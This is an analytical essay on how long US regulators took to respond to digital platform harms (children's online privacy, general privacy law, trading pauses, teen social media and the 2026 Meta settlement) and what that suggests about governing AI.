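# How long regulators took to respond to digital platform harms, and what that suggests about AI

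## What regulatory lag is, and why platforms are cited as a precedent for AI

Regulatory lag is the time between the documentation of a harm and a specified type of policy response, such as a law, an agency rule or a court order. With digital technology, it varies widely, even within one country. On 6 May 2010, US stock prices suddenly collapsed and then recovered in what is now known as the Flash Crash. Thirty-five days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US stock markets, approved rules to pause trading in a large company's stock whenever its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The SEC (2010) announced that exchanges could start applying the rules the next day.

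Privacy is the other extreme. In *Privacy Online* (2000), the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked Congress for a law to protect people's data on commercial websites. It made the request on 22 May, according to CNNMoney's *Senate eyes Net privacy* (2000). More than 26 years later, the United States still has no general federal privacy law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quoted a director of the privacy association IAPP who called the chance of one passing in 2026 "vanishingly small". In mid-November, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) was still asking for a national framework, and it counted 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws of their own.

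The two cases differ in size as well as speed. The trading pauses began as a six-month trial on S&P 500 stocks, whereas the FTC wanted to impose duties on every consumer website that collected personal information. The SEC could also approve the pauses itself under its standing authority, which is the legal power a regulator can use without a new statute. The FTC had to ask Congress for new powers, which Congress never granted.

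Digital platforms are an obvious precedent for judging whether governments will respond to the harms of artificial intelligence in weeks or in decades, partly because the same institutions are involved. Quinlan's interviewee listed catastrophic AI risk among the issues competing with privacy for Congress's few remaining working days. The laws overlap too. *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes amendments to Delaware's privacy law that will require some companies to assess the impact of profiling people for automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The platforms' harms are also old enough that there is a record of when they began and when regulators responded. How far that record applies to AI is a separate and harder question.

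### The four parts of a lag

A single total hides where the time went. Five years in which nobody in government noticed a problem call for a different remedy from five years of litigation over a finished rule. It helps to split the lag into four:

- **Recognition lag** runs from the evidence date, meaning the date from which a harm counts as documented, to the first official finding or formal step that names the harm.
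- **Decision lag** runs from that recognition to the adoption of a binding law, rule or order.
- **Implementation lag** runs from adoption to the day the duties apply.
- **Enforcement lag** runs from that day to the first sanction or compelled change in conduct.

The later parts of regulatory lag are easy to forget because news coverage tends to stop when a bill passes. Vermont enacted a comprehensive privacy law in 2026, but companies need not comply until 2028, so measuring the lag only up to enactment would understate it by more than a year.

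Some harms have had no binding response at all. For these open cases, only a minimum lag is known (statisticians call such data right-censored). Measured from the FTC's request of 22 May 2000, the decision lag for a general US privacy law had passed 26 years and 6 months by early December 2026. Dropping open cases from a comparison because they lack an end date would remove the slowest responses and make regulators look quicker than they are.

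Dividing a lag this way comes from economics. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman split the delay in government attempts to steady the economy into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. These parts correspond closely, but not exactly, to the lags in regulation. Friedman's second part covers both decision and implementation, including the time needed to print new tax forms and inform taxpayers. His division has no enforcement stage, which a central bank buying bonds doesn't need. None of the four lags above covers his third part, the wait for results. Enforcement lag ends with a sanction, and a company can pay a fine years before the harm diminishes, if it ever does.

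Two of Friedman's arguments also apply to regulation. The first is that a late response can be worse than none. A government deficit meant to cure a slump may take effect only once recovery is under way, and so add to the next swing. Similarly, a rule about a product that companies have since abandoned imposes costs and prevents little. The second is that automatic responses are generally faster than discretionary ones. Unemployment benefits rise in a recession without anyone having to diagnose it, so there is no recognition lag. The trading pauses of 2010 also rely on a preset trigger, a rule adopted in advance that automatically imposes a measure when a stated condition is met.

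Friedman also suspected a trade-off between deciding quickly and having a quick effect. A central bank can buy bonds promptly, but the purchases work slowly; public spending takes longest to arrange and then acts almost at once. Friedman called much of this analysis conjectural, and regulation may not follow the same ordering. Still, the possible trade-off is a reason not to rank responses by decision lag alone.

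### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Friedman worried about slow responses to a disturbance. Writers on technology also worry that the technology keeps changing while regulators deliberate. The claim that technology changes faster than the law governing it is called the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a collection on this problem. Andrew Askland's introduction uses online privacy as an example. Legislators write a rule to fit current practice, companies change the practice, and the rule no longer covers it. Askland considers this serious because judges and regulators cannot apply a principle well to facts they misunderstand.

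The claim is that innovation is speeding up and that agencies have slowed down at the same time, and each part needs its own evidence. *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data* (Kaal, 2016) makes the second argument, attributing the slowdown to the growing legal and evidentiary burdens on agencies that want to make a rule, gridlock between two parties, and legislators' habit of waiting for a crisis. That last cause matters for the comparison with finance. The Flash Crash was a trigger event, a sudden public incident that moves a known problem onto the political agenda, but many platform harms build up without one.

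In support of the first half of the claim, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, cites falling prices in an essay for The Bridge (2018). The price of data transit fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000. These are input prices, and they don't measure how quickly harms spread, which is what a regulator has to keep up with. Peter French's foreword to the 2011 collection warns that the gap between law and technology will grow exponentially if left alone, but it doesn't measure that gap. Dated lags from several fields can at least test the second half of the claim, by showing whether regulators have become slower and at which stage.

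Thierer also suggests that the pacing problem may often be a "pacing benefit", since markets can fix a problem before the government does. As an example, Thierer says the US Justice Department's attempt to break up Microsoft became moot once Firefox and Chrome challenged Microsoft's browser. The dates don't support this very well, because the department settled with Microsoft in 2001, before Firefox appeared in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. Competition did arrive without a break-up, but too late to explain why the department settled for less than one.

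The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could still control it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because many effects become visible only as companies deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Those same steps give people reasons to resist changing it.

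Thierer, in a follow-up for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to most technology regulation, reads the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies pre-emptively while they are young. Collingridge himself mostly recommended keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, which would let a society discover problems late and still fix them. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010), point out that Collingridge criticised the dilemma as well as stating it, and that it rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power that may not hold.

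Regulatory lag starts at the evidence date, so it excludes the early years the dilemma describes, when regulators don't yet know about the harm. Ignorance of the harm therefore can't fully explain a long lag, although officials may still have had reason to doubt the harm's size or cause.

### The objection to the "law lag" story

In both ideas, technology moves ahead and law lags behind it. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, and Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar, have each argued that this picture is misleading.

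Part of the objection is that existing law usually covers new technology already. Laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence still apply when someone uses software to commit the wrong. Bennett Moses argues that most old rules keep working and that problems arise only in particular situations: a rule's application has become uncertain, a rule now covers too much or too little, a rule has lost its purpose, or a new practice needs a rule of its own. In *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, the privacy scholar Solove (2026) complains that the law treats AI, along with many other digital technologies, as an exception and lets it escape ordinary rules. If that is right, some of what looks like slowness is a choice not to apply existing law.

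Law also helps to shape the technology it supposedly trails. Jasanoff's work stresses that legal and technical orders form together, and Thierer, from a very different political position, endorses a similar view, quoting John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's remark that "technological and social systems shape each other". Even the prospect of a law may change conduct. In 1998 the FTC found that 14% of commercial websites disclosed anything about how they handled personal information. By early 2000, after two years in which the agency had pressed the industry to regulate itself and Congress had begun considering bills, the figure was 88%. Part of the rise may come from the sampling, since the second survey covered only busy sites, and customers were also applying pressure. Still, websites clearly changed their practices without waiting for a statute.

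I think this objection refutes the slogan that digital technology is lawless, but we can still measure regulatory lag, because someone whom an old law protects on paper has to wait until a regulator or a court applies it. The objection does mean that a fair measurement must count an agency's use of a power it has held for decades as a response, just as it counts a new act of Congress.

### What counts as a response

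"Policy response" covers instruments that differ widely in speed and reach. A statute can bind a whole industry and give an agency new powers, but it needs a legislative majority, and in the United States usually the agreement of both chambers and the president. An agency rule is also binding, and more detailed, but the agency can issue it only under authority granted by statute. A court settlement ends a case against a defendant, who agrees to pay or to change its conduct. It can come sooner than a statute, but it does not bind the defendant's competitors. Self-regulation means an industry sets its own standards, and its force depends on how many companies join and what happens to those that break the rules.

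In practice, governments mix these approaches. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, drafted the 2010 rules for trading pauses, and the SEC's approval made them binding. In 2000, the FTC proposed combining a statute that set basic standards, an agency that would write the detailed rules, and continuing industry programmes.

The FTC had reached that proposal reluctantly. In June 1998 it asked Congress for a law to protect children but not one for everyone else, because it wanted to give self-regulation a chance. In 1999 a majority of its commissioners recommended more time. The commission concluded in May 2000, by three votes to two, that industry efforts alone were not enough. Its survey that year found that only 20% of the sampled sites that collected personal information followed, even in part, all four of the standard privacy principles: telling users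 what they collect, offering a choice about its use, letting people see their data, and keeping it secure. About 8% displayed a seal from an industry privacy programme. A voluntary scheme can therefore lengthen the decision lag, here by 23 months, while officials wait to see whether it works. Self-regulation is part of the history of a harm, but only a binding law, rule or order ends the decision lag.

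Four fields have records long enough to measure regulatory lag. The first is social media, where the harms include damage to teenagers' mental health and the spread of hatred and incitement to violence. Leading members of the US House were still revising a bill on children's online safety in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

Online advertising pays for much of social media and is older than it. US companies spent $267 million on internet advertisements in 1996 and $4.6 billion in 1999, according to the FTC's report. The report already covered third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between sites. Later complaints concern discrimination in who sees an advertisement, political advertising, and the market power of the companies that sell advertising space.

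Data privacy overlaps with advertising but is broader, since it covers the collection, sale and leaking of personal information for any purpose. Algorithmic trading, in which computer programs decide when to buy and sell securities, is a useful contrast with the other three because its companies are not platforms in the everyday sense and worked under a specialised regulator from the start.

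## How to date the evidence and the response, with children's online privacy as an example

The length of a regulatory lag depends on the dates chosen for the evidence of harm and for the response, and most digital harms have several defensible options for each. For example, the US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 to stop commercial websites from collecting personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Depending on which correct dates are used, the United States took either 7 months or just over 5 years to respond to the harm.

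### When a harm counts as documented

The earliest possible evidence date is that of the first public warning. For children's privacy, that warning came on 28 March 1996 from the Center for Media Education (CME), a Washington advocacy group. Its report, *Web of Deception* (Montgomery and Pasnik, 1996), described six months of monitoring online marketing. Websites offered T-shirts and prize draws in return for children's addresses and buying habits. The site for the film *Batman Forever* asked visitors to help with a "Gotham Census" that included a question about how likely they were to buy the video. KidsCom, a site for children aged 4 to 15, required a name, age, sex and e-mail address before a child could enter. Montgomery and Pasnik called their work "an early warning" and asked the FTC for a full investigation.

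One reason to date the evidence from the first warning is that a government could have acted from that day. But many warnings are wrong, and this one was only partly right. Montgomery and Pasnik also described KidsCom as a tool for tracking children's movements around the site, citing the boasts of its operator, SpectraCom. FTC staff later found that KidsCom used no cookies, kept no click-by-click record of individual computers and did not tailor advertising to individual children. They did confirm the complaint about the questionnaires.

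Dating the evidence from the first systematic study filters out more false alarms. The Center for Media Education had looked at over 30 websites and content areas, according to its 1997 joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America. Most of its examples came from prominent brands, so they couldn't show how common the practices were. In March 1998 the FTC surveyed 212 commercial children's sites and found that 89% collected personal information from children, 24% posted a privacy policy and 1% required a parent's consent.

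The drawback is that somebody has to decide to carry out a study and pay for it. Here the regulator did so itself, two years after the warning. If the lag is measured from the regulator's own survey, a regulator can make the lag look shorter by delaying the survey.

A third candidate is the date when the company privately knew of the harm. This date matters most for blame, since the company could have stopped before anyone else noticed. But outsiders usually learn of it years later, through a leak or a lawsuit, and a regulator can't respond to a document it has never seen. A company can also know about a practice without knowing that it is harmful. SpectraCom told clients in a brochure that KidsCom offered "a fast, efficient way to conduct your research". The brochure shows that the company knew why it was questioning children, but not that anyone there thought the questions were harmful.

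Official findings are the easiest to date. On 15 July 1997, FTC staff answered CME's complaint about KidsCom with a letter concluding that some of the site's practices "likely violated" the existing federal ban on unfair and deceptive conduct (FTC, 1997). KidsCom had offered children points towards prizes for answering questions about products, without disclosing that it used the answers for market research. It had also given children's names, ages and e-mail addresses to other registered users as possible pen pals. Staff pointed out that an adult posing as a child could have used these details to contact a child directly.

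An official finding works better as the end of recognition than as the starting point, because starting there omits the recognition lag, which may be the longest part of the delay. Using the letter as that finding is still open to dispute, because it gave the views of the FTC's consumer protection staff and not of its commissioners. Staff had also held a workshop on online privacy in April 1995, almost a year before CME's report, and another that covered children in June 1996. Neither workshop produced a finding, so the letter is the better marker.

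Broad expert agreement is the strictest standard for dating the evidence. It protects a regulator from criticism for not acting on weak evidence, which is useful when the question is whether a product causes an illness. But agreement rarely has a clear date, and sometimes experts never reach it. Researchers still dispute the evidence on social media and teenagers' mental health, so under this standard the response time for that harm might not have started yet.

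It also works poorly for some harms. Whether selling a child's address wrongs the child depends partly on what parents will accept, and experts have no special authority over that. FTC staff cited a 1997 survey in which 97% of parents objected to sites renting or selling children's real names and addresses to other companies.

### When a response counts

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, offers a test for the other end of the clock. The paper is about robots that run on general AI models, but the test is usable elsewhere. Only a "substantive" response ends the lag, and a response is substantive if it does at least one of these things:

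- changes an enforceable obligation
- starts a formal regulatory or competition review
- activates a funded scheme to help people adjust
- delivers material support.

Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count by themselves.

Under this test, the FTC's workshops of 1995 to 1997 did not end the lag, which seems right. The KidsCom letter is harder to classify because it changed nobody's obligations but followed an investigation of the site, which might count as a formal review. If it does, the lag ended before July 1997, even though nearly every other children's site had not changed its practices.

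In a notice of 15 March 2006, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, the FTC announced that it had finished reviewing the rule and would keep it "without modification". If opening a review counted as a response, the lag would have ended the day this review began, even though the review changed nothing. It makes more sense to treat a formal review as recognition and count only a changed obligation as a response.

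Liu also argues, more convincingly, that a time interval means little without a figure for how much of the problem the response covered. A regulator may respond quickly to the part of a problem it can see and miss the rest. COPPA protects children under 13, so whatever its lag was, that figure doesn't apply to 14-year-olds.

Several possible end dates remain, and they can be years apart. One is the date of a proposal, which shows that officials have taken the harm seriously. But proposals often fail, as did the general privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000. "Proposal" can also have more than one meaning. For COPPA, it could mean the FTC's request to Congress in June 1998 or its draft rule of 27 April 1999, and Congress passed the statute between the two.

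Adoption has a firm date and is the usual choice, but the date of application is closer to what the affected people experience.

The first sanction shows that the law has some force. On 18 April 2001 the Justice Department, at the FTC's request, filed settlements with the operators of three websites, one of them a site for girls aged 9 to 14. The companies agreed to pay a total of $100,000 and to delete the children's data they had collected since the rule took effect. The FTC (2001) described these as its first civil penalty cases under the rule. However, a first sanction is often small, its timing depends on an agency's budget and priorities, and there would never be one if everyone obeyed the law.

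The date of a measured change in conduct is the end date closest to what people care about, and the hardest to establish. KidsCom changed its practices before Congress acted. By July 1997 the site was e-mailing parents when a child registered and asking for their signed permission, by fax or post, before giving the child's details to pen pals. That was 14 months after CME filed its petition against KidsCom on 13 May 1996.

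For children's sites as a whole, the answer depends on the measure, because privacy policies spread quickly while requests for children's personal data remained almost as common. In April 2001 the FTC cited a study in which 91% of children's sites posted a privacy policy, up from 24% in 1998. The agency's own survey of 144 sites that month, published a year later (FTC, 2002), found a similar rise among sites that collected children's data. But only about half the sites met the specific notice requirements, such as telling parents that they could review the information. Youth Today's *News Briefs* (2001) reported a 2001 count by CME in which 131 of 153 sites still asked children for some personal data, a drop of only 4 percent from 1998, though fewer asked for names and postal addresses. COPPA permits collection if a parent consents, so the small drop doesn't prove that the law failed.

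### The lag for children's privacy, stage by stage

Start with CME's report and end with the first penalties, and the four parts come out as follows, rounded to whole months:

| Part | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | CME report, 28 March 1996 | FTC staff letter, 15 July 1997 | 16 |
| Decision | FTC staff letter, 15 July 1997 | Statute signed, 21 October 1998 | 15 |
| Implementation | Statute signed, 21 October 1998 | Rule in force, 21 April 2000 | 18 |
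| Enforcement | Rule in force, 21 April 2000 | First penalties filed, 18 April 2001 | 12 |
| Total | 28 March 1996 | 18 April 2001 | 61 |

The delay was spread over several stages. The longest was implementation, and Congress had planned for most of it. The statute gave the FTC one year to write the detailed rules. The agency issued them on 20 October 1999, a day before the deadline, and then allowed websites six months to comply.

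Some of these dates are less certain than the table suggests. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (1999) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 3 November, and the agency has since given that as the day it issued the rule. A two-week difference hardly matters in a lag of five years, but it would in one of 35 days, such as the response to the Flash Crash.

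The enforcement lag also depends on which case counts as the first. *Children's Privacy*, the FTC's list of its cases in this area, includes an action against the retailer Toysmart.com on 21 July 2000. Using that date would cut the lag from 12 months to 3, but the list shows only a complaint in that case and no consent order, so the penalties of 2001 are the safer choice.

Changing the start date as well as the end date gives a much wider spread:

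| Clock starts | Months to statute (October 1998) | Months to rule in force (April 2000) | Months to first penalties (April 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning, March 1996 | 31 | 49 | 61 |
| Official finding, July 1997 | 15 | 33 | 45 |
| FTC survey, March 1998 | 7 | 25 | 37 |

Measured from CME's report, the lag ranges from about two and a half years to five, depending only on the end date. The 7 months in the bottom row are calculated correctly but misleading, because that row starts from the survey, and FTC staff had named the harm eight months earlier. The recognition lag is therefore negative, and a negative lag means the evidence date is probably too late.

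### The same rule, revised

The 1996 report warned about cookies as well as questionnaires, and it recommended that sites collect no "click stream" data (the record of a user's path through a site) from children. According to *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026), the FTC added persistent identifiers such as cookies to its definition of personal information under COPPA in an amendment that took effect on 1 July 2013. The response to cookies came 17 years and 3 months after the report, compared with 4 years and 1 month for questionnaires.

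Counting from 1996 is arguably unfair here, because staff found no cookies on KidsCom and some of the report's claims about tracking were forecasts. The FTC's May 2000 report to Congress described third-party cookies at length, though not specifically for children. Counting from that report still gives a response time of 13 years.

The most recent update began in July 2019, when the FTC asked for comments on educational technology, voice-controlled devices and general-audience platforms that host other people's videos for children. It received more than 175,000. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the agency published its proposal on 11 January 2024 and the final amendments on 22 April 2025. The amendments took effect that June, but companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Among other changes, operators now need separate parental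 consent before passing a child's data to advertisers.

The FTC published the new rule 69 months after opening the review, and companies had to comply after 81 months. A change of president added a few months. The commissioners had approved the amendments on 16 January 2025, but the new administration froze unpublished rules four days later. As Keller and Heckman's *FTC Finalizes Updates to Children's Privacy Rule…Again* (2025) explains, the agency had to approve the amendments again, with minor changes.

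Even so, the revision took more than twice as long as the original response, which took 33 months from the KidsCom letter to a rule in force, including the time Congress took to pass a statute. The FTC already had all the authority it needed for the revision, but such authority only allows an agency to act quickly and doesn't require it to. Congress had set a deadline in 1998, whereas the FTC opened the 2019 review on its own initiative and could take its time.

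The 81 months is also a minimum, because it counts from an official step in July 2019 and leaves out the time the problems had existed before then. The FTC also left part of the problem unresolved when it dropped its proposals on educational technology from the final rule, to avoid conflicting with changes the Department of Education was planning.

The new duties became enforceable on 22 April 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). By early December, more than seven months later, no penalty for breaching the amended provisions had become public. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update* expected the long notice period to affect how quickly the FTC acted.

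Large COPPA settlements in the meantime may not involve the new duties. In August TikTok and its parent ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million, according to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims* (2026). The Justice Department had brought that case in 2024, before the amendments existed, so the settlement can't mark the end of the lag for the new duties. An announced settlement also isn't always final. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had refused to approve a settlement that would have vacated an earlier consent decree between the FTC and TikTok.

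### Errors that distort a measured lag

Hindsight affects which warning gets chosen as the first. On its *Web of Deception* page, the Center for Digital Democracy, CME's successor, now calls the report the "Landmark 1996 report that triggered COPPA". At the time it was one of many alarms about a medium that, by the report's own figure, almost one million children used. That August, Reason's *Cyber Seducers* (1996) mocked it as a scare about "big, hairy spiders of advertising". People remember the warnings that came true, and a historian who knows how the story ended can nearly always find an earlier one. An evidence date that rests on later tributes is a sign of this bias. To correct for it, a researcher can look for what critics said in the same year and for the parts of the warning that turned out wrong.

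Another error is to study only the harms that ended in a law. COPPA was itself selected this way, because it is a convenient example when every stage has an end date. The FTC requested a general privacy law two years later, and that effort has no end date. Liu warns of a similar problem with the paper's historical cases, Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, which are illustrations and don't show what usually happens. If every harm in a comparison has a completed response, the author probably started from a list of laws and worked backwards.

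Dropping open cases also distorts the trend over time. By the end of 2026, a harm first documented in 2023 can appear among the completed cases only if the response took less than four years, while a harm from 1996 can appear with a lag of 17 years. Responses to recent harms will therefore look faster even if regulators haven't sped up, so a steady fall in lags towards the present may be a result of dropping the open cases. Including them avoids this problem but requires a slightly different kind of average.

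An unenforced law can make a lag look shorter than it was, or hide it entirely. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices was in force before KidsCom existed, so anyone who counts laws on the books would record no lag for a practice that staff believed was probably illegal. Yet staff recommended no enforcement action. They said that the site had changed, that they had no evidence of it selling children's details, and that the practice was so widespread that a public letter would put other companies on notice. Those reasons are sensible, but other sites still received only advice about the law. A law with no cases, no penalties and no survey of compliance several years after it took effect should count only as adopted.

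Mixing jurisdictions can also distort the lag. A researcher who takes the first evidence from one country and the first response from another gets a lag that residents of neither country experienced. The same problem can arise within a country. US privacy is a completed case if the response to the FTC's request of May 2000 is the first comprehensive state privacy law, but it is still open if the response has to be an act of Congress. To avoid this mistake, a researcher can check whether the body that responded had power over the people whose harm was used to date the evidence.

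### The rules for the later timelines

Each timeline for social media, advertising, data privacy and trading uses at least two evidence dates: the first specific public warning, and either the first systematic study or the first official finding. Where documents reveal when a company privately knew of the harm, the timeline includes that date too. Each timeline also uses at least two response dates, normally when a rule was adopted and when it began to apply, along with the first sanction or measured change in conduct where there is one. A formal review counts as recognition of the harm, not as a response. Each lag is labelled with its jurisdiction, and the comparison includes open cases.

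## Social media and teenagers' mental health

Whether social media damages teenagers' mental health is much less settled than whether websites were questioning children in 1997, which nobody seriously disputed at the time. The evidence date can therefore fall anywhere from 2017 to some point in the future. Governments have acted anyway. In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. In August 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted court-enforced limits on how American teenagers use both platforms.

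### The survey evidence

There were warnings before 2017. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report in which Gwenn O'Keeffe and Kathleen Clarke-Pearson warned doctors about "Facebook depression". Critics quickly objected that the research it cited didn't show that Facebook made anyone depressed. Measuring from that report would add more than six and a half years to every lag below, but the report looks prescient mainly because of what came later.

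The first large systematic study is a better starting point. The psychologist Jean Twenge and three colleagues published it on 14 November 2017, using two national surveys of 506,820 American students aged roughly 13 to 18. Between 2010 and 2015, the number with many depressive symptoms rose by about a third, mostly among girls, and the number of teenagers who died by suicide rose by 31%. Of the students who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day, 48% reported at least one suicide-related outcome, such as having seriously considered suicide, compared with 28% of those who used devices for less than an hour.

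These surveys sampled different students each year, so they couldn't show whether device use or unhappiness came first. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. The category "electronic devices" also covered much more than social media.

In January 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, showed how much such results depend on the analyst's choices, including how to define well-being and technology use and which background factors to adjust for. They ran thousands of defensible combinations of these choices on data from 355,358 adolescents in the US and UK and examined the full range of results. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between adolescents, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The association between eating potatoes and well-being was nearly as negative.

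Twenge, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others replied in 2020 that this average mixed television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link was stronger for girls who used social media heavily. They also argued that the percentage of variation explained is a poor guide to practical importance. Suppose, for example, that there are equal numbers of light and heavy users, and that 5% of light users and 10% of heavy users are depressed. Heavy use then explains only about 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed, even though heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed.

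So a very small association is equally compatible with a serious problem for some teenagers and with no effect at all. Larger surveys of the same kind can't show which is true.

### What Meta's own researchers found

Meta was privately studying the same question. On 14 September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A March 2020 presentation gave a similar figure, 32%, for girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

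Meta replied that some of the research involved as few as 40 teenagers, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These are fair points about the science, and the teenagers' own explanations for how they felt are weak evidence of cause. The slides are much better evidence of what people inside Meta believed.

A second disclosure came in November 2025, in court filings by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The filings described Project Mercury, a 2020 study that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen to test the effects of quitting Facebook. After a week off Facebook, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then ended the project and suppressed the results, even though some of its staff considered them valid.

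Meta answered that Mercury was a flawed pilot, and that people who thought Facebook was bad for them had naturally felt better after leaving it. Expectations could affect the results because participants know they have left Facebook, but published research has the same weakness. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid randomly chosen adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. The economists circulated the result in January 2019, so outside researchers already had evidence much like Mercury's. Neither study was specifically about teenagers.

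### Evidence of cause, and two official reviews

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided the expectation problem by using Facebook's gradual opening to US colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference is Facebook's effect. They estimated that access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

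This study is probably the best causal evidence of the period, but it concerns college students using an early Facebook on computers, before recommendation algorithms and smartphones. Applying it to a 13-year-old on Instagram requires assuming that the effects are similar. Good evidence can also take a long time to arrive. The journal published the paper in November 2022, some 18 years after the first students joined Facebook.

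Two official reviews in 2023 reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. On 23 May the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, issued an advisory warning of a "profound risk of harm" to young people from social media. It cited research that found adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on it had double the risk of poor mental health. In December a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

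Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. The Surgeon General asked whether anyone had shown the products to be safe enough for children, and the committee asked whether anyone had shown them to cause harm across the population. Researchers also disagree about how large the effect is, which teenagers it affects, and how much of the rise in teenage depression it explains. The response time can be counted from November 2017 if the standard is a large systematic study, or from November 2022 if it is causal evidence. If the standard is broad expert agreement, it has not yet been met.

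### The American lawsuits

In the United States, the leak quickly led to an investigation of Instagram, which a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced on 18 November 2021, two months after the newspaper reports. More than 30 states sued Meta together in federal court on 24 October 2023, and others filed separate cases in their own courts.

The states relied mainly on their existing consumer-protection laws and also accused Meta of breaking the federal children's privacy act, but their cases still moved slowly. Meta argued that it was protected by Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' liability for users' posts. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026 that the law did not automatically bar claims about product design, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026). In June, the federal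 judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to decide the states' case before trial. She found genuine factual disputes over deception and harmful design, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

New Mexico won its trial against Meta in 2026. In May, Meta settled the first school-district case, from Kentucky, less than four weeks before its trial date, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). The multistate trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with four states presenting their claims. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted publicly, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The states also accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of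 promoting a "Take a Break" feature that few teenagers used.

Meta settled on 26 August, eight days into the trial. The jury never decided whether Instagram had harmed anyone, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

### What Meta agreed to

Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment within hours, although several reports that day described the deal as awaiting approval. She called the terms "fair, reasonable, and equitable", according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. The Daily Journal reported that she had also raised concerns about ways to get around the parental controls. States with cases in their own courts need separate judgments before Meta pays them.

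The published totals differ. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the court documents and found $12.19 billion guaranteed over ten years and a maximum of $17.21 billion. About $459 million of that settles older complaints about user data. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's own total as $18 billion, with about $12.7 billion guaranteed. The difference appears to come mostly from a separate agreement with Texas.

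For teenagers in the participating states, the main terms are:

- **Time:** two hours a day by default across Instagram and Facebook combined. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count, and only a parent can raise the limit.
- **Night:** a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., again with an exception for messaging.
- **Design:** hidden like counts, no cosmetic-surgery filters, and pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes in a day.
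- **Age:** checks on every user within a year, with annual outside testing of the methods.

The time limits and night block last for five years. The judgment took effect on 27 August 2026, and Meta has four months from then to introduce the pauses and up to six months for most of the other changes. The two-hour limit and the night block may therefore not reach teenagers until late February 2027, almost five and a half years after the leak.

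The agreement's restrictions also tighten automatically if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all take on equivalent duties. Meta's limit then drops to an hour per app, and the night block widens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Most of the contingent money depends on the same condition, plus matching payments by the richest competitors. This gives the states a strong reason to pursue those companies next, and Meta keeps about $5 billion if the states fail.

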